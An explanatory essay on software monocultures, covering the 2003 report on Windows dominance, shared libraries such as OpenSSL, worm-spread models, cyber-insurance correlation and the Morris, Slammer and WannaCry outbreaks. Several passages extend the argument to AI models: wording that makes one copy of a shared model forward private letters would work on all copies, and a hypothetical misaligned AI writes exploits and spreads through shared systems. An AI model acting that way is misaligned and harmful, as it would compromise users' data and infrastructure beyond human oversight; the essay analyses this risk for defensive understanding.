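# Software and AI model monocultures and the reach of a single exploit

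## What is a software monoculture, and who warned about it?

A software monoculture is a population of computers that mostly run the same software and therefore share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a field sown with a single variety. Computer security specialists borrowed it because someone who finds a way into one of these computers has found a way into nearly all of them. The debate over how much this matters became public in September 2003, when seven specialists published a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows. The debate has since spread to the libraries that programmers build into otherwise different products, to cloud platforms and to AI models.

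In a hypothetical town, the hospital, the bank, the waterworks and most households use the same email program. Its programmer reserved space for a sender's name of up to a hundred characters but forgot to check the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring part of the computer's memory, and a carefully written one can place instructions there that the computer then carries out. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what it should not. The message with the overlong name is an *exploit*, a working method, often a program, that uses a vulnerability. Once the program's maker learns of the problem, it can issue a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the machines where somebody installs it, so the waterworks stays vulnerable if it delays the update.

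A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers exploit, or could exploit, before a patch exists. Until then, careful people in the town are as exposed as careless ones. Now suppose the overlong message takes effect on arrival, before anyone opens it, and then mails a copy of itself to every address it finds. It is now a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. It spreads quickly because everyone in the town uses the same mail program, which makes the town a *monoculture*. If half the residents had used a different program, the message would have been harmless to them.

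AI models can form a monoculture too. A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so copies with the same weights are the same model. If the townspeople all let one model sort and answer their mail, wording that gets one copy to forward private letters will probably work on the others. The attacker in the story has so far been a person, but it could also be a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

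### A lesson from biology

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued that identical computers have the same weakness as a species with little genetic variety or an ecosystem dominated by a few species, both of which are more vulnerable to disease. Once someone has a method for breaking into one computer, they wrote, every computer with the same configuration is vulnerable to it, and the danger grows with the number of connected copies.

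They credited an earlier observation, made after the Morris worm spread across the Internet in November 1988. The Internet then had about 60,000 computers, and most were never in danger because the worm could run only on Sun workstations and VAX machines. One of its exploits, an overlong input much like the one in the mail example, worked only on the VAX. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account of how a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed the worm, listed "Diversity is good" among its lessons and pointed to the analogy with genetic diversity. Dan Geer, a manager at MIT, helped deal with the outbreak. The university's Statistics Center called him in because its machines were reinfecting one another faster than the staff could clean them.

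Forrest and her colleagues wanted to vary programs without having anyone write each one twice. They modified a compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, to add random padding to the stack, a working area of memory. Whenever a program set aside more than 16 bytes of the stack, the compiler added between 8 and 64 bytes. An overflow exploit depends on knowing the exact distance from the start of the input to the place where the program stores the address of the code to run next. The padding makes that distance differ between compiled copies, so an exploit that works on one copy will probably fail on another. The change defeated a published attack on a Linux printing program, adding almost no processor time and using about 10 to 15 percent more stack space. This was only one simple attack on one program, and Forrest and her colleagues acknowledged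 that many security holes lie in what a program does by design, which rearranging its memory doesn't fix.

### The argument of the 2003 report

Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy, when he and six others took up the other way of getting variety, which is to use different products. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) starts from society's dependence on networked computers. Power, food distribution, air traffic control, emergency services and banking all need them, so a threat to the computers also threatens society. But most attacks are a nuisance or a private loss. Geer and his colleagues argued that to endanger a whole society, an attack must either hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or cascade from one machine to the next. A government can concentrate people and money on guarding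 the unique targets because they are few and known, but it can't do the same for every desktop computer in the country.

Cascades depend on attacks spreading easily from one machine to the next. The big worms of the preceding years spread fast, the authors wrote, because they required little guesswork about the next machine. Geer made the point more sharply a little later in *Monoculture* (2003), a magazine exchange with Dave Aucsmith. He wrote that spread is easiest when all platforms are exactly alike, because all that remains is to find machines not yet attacked. Aucsmith replied that diversity has drawbacks of its own.

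The report's central point is that identical spare machines protect a service against breakdowns but not against attacks. Engineers keep a second copy of whatever might break, which works cheaply because breakdowns are mostly accidents with separate causes. The disk in one server has no reason to fail in the same hour as the disk in the other. But if the hospital in the example keeps a reserve mail server that runs the same program as the main one, the message that compromised the main server will also compromise the reserve, and adding a hundred more reserves wouldn't help. A different kind of machine does limit the attack, because the exploit doesn't work on it. Geer and colleagues compared this to a farmer planting more than one crop and to investors diversifying their holdings.

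*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* cited the research firm IDC, which put Windows at 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and the online researcher OneStat.com, which put its worldwide share above 97 percent. Both figures describe desktop computers. Microsoft had no majority in servers, and the report's authors declined to discuss them at the launch, according to Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*. That is a real gap, since much of what society depends on runs on servers. Judging from the report, they would have replied that a cascade gets its strength from desktops, because each year people with less training were using more powerful machines, and whoever hijacks those machines gets their computing power for free.

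Customers who saw the danger could in principle have bought something else, but few did, which the report attributes to lock-in. Microsoft connected its applications to its operating system through complex, undocumented interfaces that it could change at any time, so competitors could not easily build substitutes for the pieces. Customers' files, and those of everyone they corresponded with, were in Microsoft Office formats, which kept even those who wanted to leave from switching. The report cites Apple's Safari browser as evidence that none of this was technically necessary, because Apple had built Safari around an ordinary library that other programmers could replace.

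They argued that the same integration made Windows less secure because it merged separate pieces of software into larger ones that no single person understood. An attacker needs only one way into such a system, so a defender has to block them all. Past some level of complexity, a repair is likely to introduce a new flaw, and they thought Windows had already passed that level.

Geer and colleagues also argued that two groups had given up on keeping pace with Microsoft's patches. By 16 September 2003, the company had issued 39 that year, about one every six days. Ordinary users did not understand the updates and did not want to. Operators of critical systems understood them, but interruptions were so costly that they could not install a patch without long testing. As a result, attackers could still use many flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. The Slammer worm, for example, exploited a flaw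 that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

The danger in a monoculture comes from machines that are both alike and unpatched, because a shared flaw does little harm once everybody has patched it. The report's best point, which commentators tend to overlook, is that the operators with the most to lose could be among the slowest to patch.

Their best-known proposal is that no operating system should make up more than 50 percent of the installed base in a critical industry or in a government. They preferred to make Microsoft offer Office on competing systems and publish its interfaces, with governments setting an example through their own purchases. They did not want a court to split Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would replace one monopoly with two.

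They also wrote that the ceiling "would moot monoculture risk", which overstates its effect. A 50 percent rule would usefully limit the damage from any single exploit, but one exploit could still compromise half the computers in a country's electricity industry, and an attacker with an exploit for each of two systems could compromise all of them. The limit's value also depends on the two systems having no important parts in common, a condition the report did not examine.

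### Did Windows have 15 to 35 times as many flaws?

The report's estimate of flaws in Microsoft's operating systems is poorly supported. Geer and colleagues started from "consensus estimates" that these systems had four to six times as much code as their competitors. Software engineers often treat complexity as proportional to the square of the amount of code, so they squared the ratio and concluded, without counting any flaws, that the default assumption must be 15 to 35 times as many. The only reference for the passage is an article in the magazine *Wired*.

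In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray counted the vulnerabilities known by early 2005 in several versions of Windows and of Red Hat Linux, a widely used distribution of the free Linux operating system.

| System | Release | Lines of code (millions) | Known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 1996 | 16 | 179 |
| Windows 2000 | 2000 | 35 | 170 |
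| Windows XP | 2001 | 40 | 88 |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 2000 | 17 | 118 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 2001 | 30 | 164 |

The premise about code size looks doubtful. Wheeler's *More Than a Gigabuck* (2001) had counted more than 30 million lines of code in Red Hat Linux 7.1, not far short of Windows 2000. The comparison is a little unfair to Linux, since a Linux package includes many applications that Microsoft sold separately. Still, the two systems had 164 and 170 known vulnerabilities, far from a ratio of 15. The squaring rule also predicts poorly among Microsoft's own products. Windows 2000 had more than twice the code of Windows NT 4.0, so the rule would predict nearly five times as many flaws, but it had slightly fewer known vulnerabilities (though NT had been out for almost four years longer).

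These counts also have limits. The Windows XP count was low because the system was new. By June 2006 it had risen to 173, according to Colorado State University (2006), while the count for Red Hat Linux 6.2 was still 117. Alhazmi and colleagues warned against ranking the two families by known vulnerabilities alone, because much of the risk comes from undiscovered ones. They also noted that people search hardest for vulnerabilities in the systems with the most users. That should have raised the Windows counts, so it doesn't support the report's claim. The true ratio remains unknown, and there is no good reason to think it was close to 15.

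The inflated number barely affects the case against a monoculture, which depends only on the shared software having some exploitable flaws, as all large programs do. Perry Metzger, one of the report's seven authors, told reporters at the launch that if every machine on earth ran Apple's Mac OS X, "it would be the same problem", as Ward reported. The inflated number mainly made it easier to read the report as an attack on one company.

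### How people received it

The choice of publisher also encouraged that reading. The report was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included Microsoft's rivals Oracle, Sun and America Online. The association had long taken part in antitrust proceedings against Microsoft. The report's introduction accused Microsoft of making its software complex to shut competitors out illegally. The association and the authors both said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

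The report appeared on Wednesday, 24 September 2003. On Thursday @stake, which counted Microsoft among its customers, announced that Geer no longer worked there and that his last day had been the previous Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, however, Geer had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee. In *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, Fisher (2003) reported Geer's view that the company's statements could not all be true. @stake and Microsoft both denied that Microsoft was involved in the dismissal, and Geer thought nobody would ever be able to prove it either way. He also said that he had asked nine academics to sign the report and that all had declined, most of them because they worried about their funding. Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, who had read drafts but stayed out for other reasons, called the firing intimidation.

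Fewer people disputed the report's premise than this reaction might suggest. Chris Wysopal, @stake's own director of research, accepted that technological diversity lowers risk but complained that the report was one-sided. Jim Hurley, an analyst at the Aberdeen Group, disagreed with the premise, telling the E-Commerce Times that the biological model was "a crock of garbage" and that the problem was how systems control who may do what. If he was right, the design of access controls would explain why each machine was weak, but not why so many fell to the same attack.

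Within two weeks, a House hearing had taken up the subject with the Department of Homeland Security. The National Science Foundation also gave $750,000 for a study of diversity in computer systems. Buyers did almost nothing, and three years later Windows still had 97 percent of the desktop market. Security managers and analysts interviewed for eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) repeatedly gave the reason that each additional system needs its own specialists and standardising is cheaper. Microsoft meanwhile announced that Windows Vista would place key pieces of a program at random positions in memory, a technique related to one Forrest's group had tried in 1997. Geer claimed "total vindication", which was an overstatement, because his report had called for different products and Vista only added random variation within one.

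### From Windows to shared parts

In *Trends in cyber security*, a talk to the US National Reconnaissance Office, Geer (2013) said that critical monocultures seemed to be increasing and that many consisted of small built-in computers that last for years and that nobody can reach for repairs. In April 2014, news broke of Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a free library that websites and devices use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had gone unnoticed for two years and let attackers obtain user names, passwords and the certificates that sites use to prove their identity.

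Heartbleed differed from the picture of 2003 because the machines it exposed came from many makers and did many different jobs. They all used OpenSSL, a *shared component*, meaning a library, service or tool built into many otherwise different products. Geer, writing in Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, called it a common-mode failure, the engineer's term for a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. Correcting the code took only one line, but it was hard to get the correction to every place that had the code. He also thought the world had been lucky, since OpenSSL was not used widely enough to count as a monoculture on the scale of the Internet. "Only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure," he wrote, calling all other failures local tragedies. In his account, the monoculture problem in critical infrastructure had once been about Windows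 and was now about small devices and the chips inside them. His example was home and small-business routers, most of them years out of date and with no way to update them, which an attacker with little skill could take over without the owner noticing.

A few months later, Geer and Corman (2014) reported figures on shared components. They wrote that more than 90 percent of modern applications are mostly assembled from components other people wrote. When a component has a known vulnerability, the projects that use it should switch to the repaired version. An early analysis by Sonatype, which employed Corman and runs the largest repository of such components, found that projects had done this for only 41 percent of the vulnerable components they used directly. The switch took an average of 390 days, or 224 days for the worst vulnerabilities. One cryptography package had a flaw of the highest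 severity that was repaired in 2008, but the unrepaired version still drew 4,000 requests in 2013. Sonatype's figures cover free components and don't show how commercial firms handle theirs, but the delay would matter even if the true average were half as long.

Shared libraries also undermine the 50 percent rule, because a government could divide its computers evenly between two operating systems and still have the same library in both. It might not be able to tell, since suppliers often don't know what their products contain. No one can recall a faulty free library the way a car maker can recall the model with a faulty part. Geer and Corman therefore asked for software ingredient lists, so that users could see whether a newly discovered flaw affected them.

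Geer saw three possible responses to the risk, each with drawbacks. People could stop installing new systems until they understood the ones they had, which he considered the hardest option politically. They could demand proof that a system is harmless before anyone deploys it, as regulators do with drugs, but he thought this would slow innovation and need some threat of force behind it. Or they could make recovery so fast that nobody notices the failure, which he said would mean removing people from the process. He also wanted a rule that if a company stops maintaining code that many people depend on, someone else should get the right to take it over.

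Since then, two more kinds of sharing have become common. Many organisations rent computing from a few cloud platforms, companies that run their customers' software in their own data centres, and many products contain the same few AI models. Either could recreate the problem of 2003 on a larger scale, though neither is certain to. A cloud company can patch its own machines, unlike the maker of a router that its owner has forgotten, and it is unclear how many weaknesses AI models from different developers share. The possible attackers have also changed. Geer and his co-authors were thinking of criminals, terrorists and clever virus writers, who are limited in number and cannot work without rest. A misaligned AI that could find vulnerabilities and write exploits on its own would not have those limits, and a few widely shared systems might give it access to much of a society before the many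 separate owners had installed a patch. Whether that could happen depends first on how much further one exploit reaches when the machines are alike.

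## How much does sharing software multiply one exploit?

Suppose a country has a million computers that all run one product, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone exploits a flaw that ruins them all. On average, the country loses 10,000 machines a year. If it instead uses ten products, each on 100,000 machines and each with the same 1 percent chance, each product accounts for an average loss of 1,000 machines a year, so the total is still 10,000. In this example, variety changes how the losses are distributed but doesn't reduce the average.

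If the flaws are independent, so that a bad year for one product doesn't make a bad year for another more likely, the chance that none of the ten products has a bad year is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 percent. In the other 9.6 percent of years, the country loses at least a tenth of its machines.

| Machines lost in a year | One product | Ten independent products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90.4% |
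| Exactly 100,000 | 0% | 9.1% |
| 200,000 or more | 1% | 0.4% |
| Half or more | 1% | about 1 in 40 million |
| All | 1% | 1 in 10^20 |

The country with ten products has a bad year about once a decade but almost never loses everything, which happens to the country with one product about once a century.

Ten products and one shared product lose the same number of machines on average, but the harm per machine grows as more are lost. A country that has lost a tenth of its computers can run its hospitals and banks on the rest, while one that has lost them all may have no working machines to use for repairs. Economists call a preference for the ten products risk aversion, which *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) describes as a willingness to give up some expected wealth in return for less variance. A society that can't survive total loss should be willing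 to pay quite a lot for the ten products.

Repairs make the case stronger. Say technicians can restore 1,000 machines a day. After a total loss the work takes 1,000 days and the average machine is out for 500. After the loss of one tenth, it takes 100 days and the average machine is out for 50. Counted in days of lost use, the expected damage is 5 million machine-days a year with one product and about 500,000 with ten. (This may flatter variety somewhat, since a repair that works on one of a million identical machines works on all of them.)

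Using ten products instead of one helps only where the services that run different products can stand in for one another, so there has to be a mix of products among the hospitals and another among the power stations. If every hospital runs the first product, every power station the second and so on, and the country needs every one of these services to function, then it fails in 9.6 percent of years, compared with 1 percent if they all share one product.

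The calculation is also very sensitive to the assumption that the products fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each product's risk comes from a library that all ten contain. Each product still has a 1 percent chance of ruin, but there is now a 0.1 percent chance that all ten fall together. The country then loses everything about once in a thousand years, which is a tenth as often as with a single product but 10^17 times as often as the table suggests. Adding an eleventh product with the same library would not reduce that risk.

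### How fast a worm spreads

The discussion so far assumes that a flaw ruins all the machines that have it at the same time. A worm has to find those machines first, and the share of machines running the vulnerable product also affects how quickly it finds them. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) calculates this effect for a worm that picks Internet addresses at random and tries its exploit on each one.

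Let *V* be the number of vulnerable machines, *A* the number of possible addresses, *s* the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, and *a* the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected. There are then *aV* infected machines, which together make *s* × *aV* attempts a second. An attempt succeeds if it lands on a vulnerable machine that the worm doesn't already have, and the chance of that is *V*(1 − *a*)/*A*. Multiplying the two gives the number of new infections per second, and dividing by *V* turns it into a fraction:

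d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a* (1 − *a*), where *K* = *sV*/*A*

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. While *a* is small, (1 − *a*) is close to 1 and the worm grows exponentially, doubling every 0.693/*K* seconds. Later, most attempts hit machines that the worm already controls, and growth levels off. The product's popularity affects the growth rate through *V*, so halving the number of vulnerable machines halves that rate.

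A worm might make 4,000 attempts a second among the 2^32 addresses (about 4.3 billion) of the older Internet addressing system. With 100,000 vulnerable machines, *K* would be 4,000 × 100,000 / 2^32, or 0.093 per second.

| | 100,000 vulnerable | 10,000 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 7.4 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Time from one infected machine to half | 2 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time from one infected machine to 95 percent | 2.6 minutes | 22 minutes |

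By the time the first worm has infected 50,000 machines, the second has infected about three. Users of the rarer product benefit both because the worm has fewer victims to find and because everyone has longer to notice and respond. Staniford and colleagues therefore expected attackers to concentrate on widely deployed, uniform services, where a worm could spread faster and reach more machines.

They checked the algebra with a simulated worm that made 10 attempts a second against 300,000 vulnerable machines. The formula gives a growth rate of 2.5 per hour, and the curve fitted to the simulation had a rate of 2.6. They also fitted the model to the Code Red worm of 2001, which grew at 1.8 per hour in July but only 0.7 when it resumed spreading on 1 August. Since the program hadn't changed, they inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. That inference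 is sensible, but it uses the model to estimate the repairs, so it can't also test the model.

The equation holds only if each attempt is an independent random draw from all addresses, every infected machine is equally fast, and nobody patches or disconnects anything during the outbreak. Code Red II, a separate worm that used the same flaw, did not meet the first condition. It made three eighths of its attempts within the infected machine's own block of 65,536 addresses, which often belonged to one organisation. If 1,000 machines in such a block are vulnerable, an attempt there succeeds about 1.5 percent of the time. A random attempt across the whole Internet, with 100,000 vulnerable machines, succeeds about 0.002 percent of the time. So a worm can spread quickly through an office whose machines all run the same software, even if the country as a whole uses a variety of software.

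A second exploit can remove the protection that comes from using a rarer product. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a worm that has spread through a common flaw can then scan for a rarer one. In the example above, 100,000 infected machines would make 400 million attempts a second, and each address would receive one about every 11 seconds. The 10,000 users of the rarer product would lose 95 percent of their machines in about half a minute, compared with 22 minutes for a worm that exploited only their product.

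### When the attacker already has a list

A worm that picks targets at random spreads more slowly when few machines run the vulnerable software, because most of its attempts hit machines it can't infect. An attacker who knows in advance where the vulnerable machines are avoids this delay.

Staniford and colleagues described how this would work for the 12.6 million web servers then on the Internet. A list of their addresses would take up 48 megabytes, and an attacker with a fast connection could compile it in about two hours by checking every Internet address. The first copy of the worm would divide the list into, say, ten parts, infect one machine from each part and give that machine the rest of the part to infect. Each new copy would do the same. They estimated that a flaw in Microsoft's web server would make 26 percent of the list vulnerable, or about 3 million machines. Seven rounds of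 tenfold growth would be enough to reach them all, and the worm would spread in less than 30 seconds.

The time now depends on the number of rounds, which is the logarithm of the number of targets. At three seconds a round, a perfect list of 100,000 machines takes five rounds, or 15 seconds, and a list of 10,000 takes four, or 12 seconds. The rarer product's machines are therefore all compromised slightly sooner. Rarity no longer makes them harder to find, though it still limits the exploit to 10,000 machines.

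Two years later, in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) wrote that the estimate of 30 seconds had been much too high. They simulated a worm small enough to fit in a single packet, using measured Internet delays and the sending rates of real infected machines. The simulated worm reached 95 percent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. Nobody had reported such a worm in the wild, and the figure assumes an attacker with a complete list of vulnerable machines and an excellent connection. Even if the worm took a hundred times as long, it would need only 51 seconds, too little time for a person to react.

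Lists go out of date, and Staniford and colleagues showed that this can hurt the attacker badly. If a machine near the start of the chain turns out not to be vulnerable, every machine it was supposed to infect may escape. Suppose that a tenth of the entries are wrong, independently of one another, and that the worm has no backup route. It then has a 53 percent chance (0.9 to the sixth power) of reaching a machine with six others ahead of it in the chain. An attacker can reduce the problem with shorter chains or overlapping lists. Still, the result suggests that software variety helps more when outsiders can't tell which machine runs what.

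### What one exploit earns

Finding a flaw and turning it into a reliable exploit takes work, but using the exploit on one more machine takes almost none. If developing the exploit costs *C* and it compromises *n* machines, the cost per machine is *C*/*n*, and the attack is profitable when a machine is worth more than that to the attacker.

Say an exploit costs a million dollars to develop and a hijacked machine is worth five dollars. A criminal who hijacks a million identical machines makes a profit of 4 million dollars, but would lose half a million on a product with 100,000 users and so would leave it alone. If the country runs ten products of that size, all of them may be too small to be worth attacking, and variety would then also lower the average loss. The opening calculation couldn't show this because it fixed the chance of a ruinous flaw at 1 percent whatever the product's size.

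Software diversity protects against an attacker only to the extent that the attacker cares about the cost per machine. A spy who wants one ministry's files needs one exploit for whatever software that ministry runs, however popular it is elsewhere. If a country's machines are split among ten products and each exploit costs 1 million dollars, someone who wants to disable the entire country must pay 10 million dollars instead of 1 million. That is a real obstacle, but the cost grows only in proportion to the number of products, so if exploits become ten times cheaper to develop, the total falls back to 1 million dollars.

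The tenfold increase in work also depends on the ten exploits being independent. If the attacker learns something about the second product from writing the first exploit, perhaps because both teams of programmers made the same mistake, the later exploits take less work. Failed attempts, however, can make the attack harder. On a forum for network operators, someone signing as sean asked how realistic diversity was as a defence. One person replied that with ten equally common products, an attacker who can't tell them apart will fail nine times out of ten, and each failure may set off an alarm. The same person called the scenario unrealistic because vendor lock-in kept customers from switching products.

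### What correlation does to an insurer

An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a claim in a given year, expects 100 claims a year with a standard deviation of about 10. It can set aside money for a bad year and be fairly sure of having enough. If the clients all run the same software, one exploit can lead to many claims at once, and the insurer can no longer be as sure that its reserve will cover them.

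*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes correlation between the machines inside a firm from correlation between different firms insured by the same company. A dishonest employee can damage many of one firm's systems without affecting any other firm, so insider attacks have high correlation within a firm and low correlation between firms. A worm can cause high correlation both within and between firms. Correlation within a firm affects how much it wants to buy insurance, while correlation between firms determines what the insurer has to charge.

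One of the models they fitted, the beta-binomial, shows how little correlation it takes to upset the insurer. With *N* clients, a chance π of a claim and a correlation ρ between any two clients, the variance of the number of claims is

*N*π(1 − π) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

With ρ at zero, this gives the standard deviation of 10 above. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 100, as large as the expected number of claims. Signing up more clients doesn't help, because pooling averages out independent risks but not the risk that all clients share. With a million clients, the insurer expects 10,000 claims and the standard deviation is also about 10,000, compared with about 100 if the risks were independent.

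According to Böhme and colleagues, fear of a "cyber hurricane" led reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to stop covering such risks in the early 2000s. The real correlation is harder to establish. Böhme and Kataria made rough estimates using decoy computers that record attacks on them, but decoys measure only how often attackers try, not how well real firms defend themselves or how much they lose.

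Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, looked at a single organisation choosing between one product and two. They dropped the assumption that the products have nothing in common, so some attacks work on both and others on only one. If the first product faces attacks at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of *m*, and each rate includes attacks at a rate of *c* that work on both, then the chance that a given attack works on both is *c*/(1 + *m* − *c*). If the two rates are equal and a fifth of each product's attacks are shared, 11 percent of all attacks work on both products. If half are shared, a third do.

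They proved that when the two products face comparable rates of attack, the mixture is better for any risk-averse owner (second-order stochastic dominance). The condition about rates matters because if the second product draws three times as many attacks as the first and they have none in common, an even split doubles the expected number of failures compared with using the first product alone. An owner might still want the mixture as protection against total loss, but would have to accept more failures on average, and buying a badly made alternative for the sake of variety could easily be a mistake.

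### How many varieties break a chain of infection

Some worms, like the one in the earlier mail example, can reach only the contacts of the machines they infect. Software variety can then also protect some vulnerable machines, because the worm can't reach them if every path to them goes through a machine that the exploit doesn't work on.

O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, treated assigning software to machines as a map-colouring problem. Each machine is a country, each software package is a colour, and neighbours should differ wherever possible. They tried several methods of assigning packages on a network built from their university's email records, and found that combinations of methods withstood attack better than any single one. O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) later found that even random assignment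 makes it harder for an infection to sustain itself, and that planned assignment does better.

As a rough rule, random assignment contains an exploit only when there are more packages than the average machine has contacts. If a machine has *k* contacts on average and there are *q* equally common packages, about *k*/*q* of its contacts run the same package. When that number is above 1, each infected machine can pass the exploit to more than one other and long chains form, but below 1 the chains die out. In a randomly connected network of 1,000 machines with 15 contacts each on average, an exploit can reach practically all of the 500 machines that run the vulnerable package if there are two packages. With ten packages, the largest connected group contains roughly 58 of the 100 machines that run it, and it takes more than 15 packages to leave only small groups.

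Planning which machines run which package reduces the number of packages needed. In *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring* (2018), Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues started from a random assignment and let machines switch, one after another, to the package that the fewest of their contacts were running. On simulated networks of 1,000 machines with 12 to 15 contacts on average, ten packages were enough that almost no machines shared a package with a contact. On a real email network of 1,133 people at a Spanish university, they reported that "just a handful" of packages broke the network into small pieces.

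These results are probably too optimistic for most organisations. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues found that networks with tight communities are harder to divide, and offices are tight communities whose members usually get the same software because they work together. There may also be too few products to choose from. O'Donnell acknowledged in *Security through network-wide diversity assignment* that, for business and technical reasons, few packages do the same job while being truly distinct. All of the network results also depend on the assumption that an exploit for one package fails on every other, which would be false if the exploit targeted a library that several packages share.

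Arranging different packages across a network protects machines only if the attacker has to follow the connections between them. Someone with a list of addresses and a flaw that is reachable from the Internet can attack each machine directly, and then the arrangement protects no one. Dividing the machines evenly among ten packages would still limit one exploit to a tenth of them if the packages don't share the flaw, so the benefit depends on how often real products fail together. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) still described the security benefit of software diversity as intuitive but not yet quantified.

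## What have single shared flaws done so far?

Researchers can't release an exploit across a country as an experiment, so the evidence on how far a shared flaw reaches comes from a few outbreaks and accidents that investigators studied afterwards. Because these are the famous cases, they are a poor guide to how often such events happen. Vendors patch thousands of flaws a year, and hardly any of them lead to an outbreak. The famous cases are better evidence of how many exposed machines a working exploit compromises once it is released, though that number depends heavily on which machines one counts as exposed.

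### Three worms

The Morris worm of November 1988 is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the Internet at the time, but the evidence for that figure is weak. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traces it to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT, which somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked around over the Internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Nobody knew how many Sun and VAX machines were vulnerable, so the share of vulnerable machines that the worm reached is unknown.

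No patch existed when the worm appeared on a Wednesday evening, and by early the next morning it had infected thousands of machines. Programmers posted a repair for one of its two software flaws on Thursday morning and for the other by late that night, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. Many had disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but also made it harder to hear about the repairs. Even with both patches, the worm could still have spread by guessing passwords and by using lists of trusted machines that let users log in without one. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches. Officials at one large vendor told GAO that a single fix required about twelve patches, because the company sold three or four kinds of computer with several versions of the Unix operating system on each.

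Slammer is the only one of the three worms that clearly reached nearly every machine it could. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database and began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treated this as a minimum, because errors in the worm's random-number generator hid some machines from their monitors. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same group, gives an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts to infect others per second. With these two measurements, the logistic formula implies about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which fits the count well.

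The 90 percent is a share of only the machines that were both reachable and unpatched. It excludes machines whose owners had installed Microsoft's six-month-old patch. Without a count of those machines, the figure can't show whether Slammer reached most of the world's SQL Server machines or only a small part.

Defenders reacted too late to stop Slammer's spread. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending 55 million probes a second and had choked many of the networks they were using, which slowed the worm's growth. Soon there were few machines left to infect. Many sites blocked the traffic within an hour, which was easy because the worm used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that little else needed, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. Slammer carried no destructive instructions. The harm came from the flood of traffic, which disabled some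 of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many owners might never have learned that their machines were infected.

WannaCry, which struck in May 2017, was ransomware, a program that encrypts a machine's files and demands money for the key. It was also a worm, and it spread between Windows machines using EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency exploit that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, 59 days before the outbreak. The attack ran from 07:44 to 15:03 UTC on 12 May, according to the encyclopedia article *WannaCry ransomware attack*.

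The WannaCry outbreak ended because each copy of the worm first tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, found that nobody owned the address and registered it. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to track infected machines (Hutchins, 2017), and at first he didn't know that this one was an off switch. The worm was a monoculture too, so one registration disabled its copies everywhere. Others then tried to undo this by flooding the company's servers with traffic, but the servers stayed online.

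The number of machines WannaCry hit is unclear, though the common figure is 200,000. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand before the kill switch was activated, then entered 2 to 3 million without harming them. A few weeks later, Kryptos Logic's chief executive told Congress that 1 to 2 million may have been affected before the switch, according to Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*. The two estimates don't fit together well. Both are extrapolated from contacts with the kill-switch address, and one Internet address may represent a single computer or thousands. "Hundreds of thousands" is the safer estimate of how many machines lost files.

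The best record of WannaCry's consequences comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack affected at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and related services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution and were using pen and paper. Five emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

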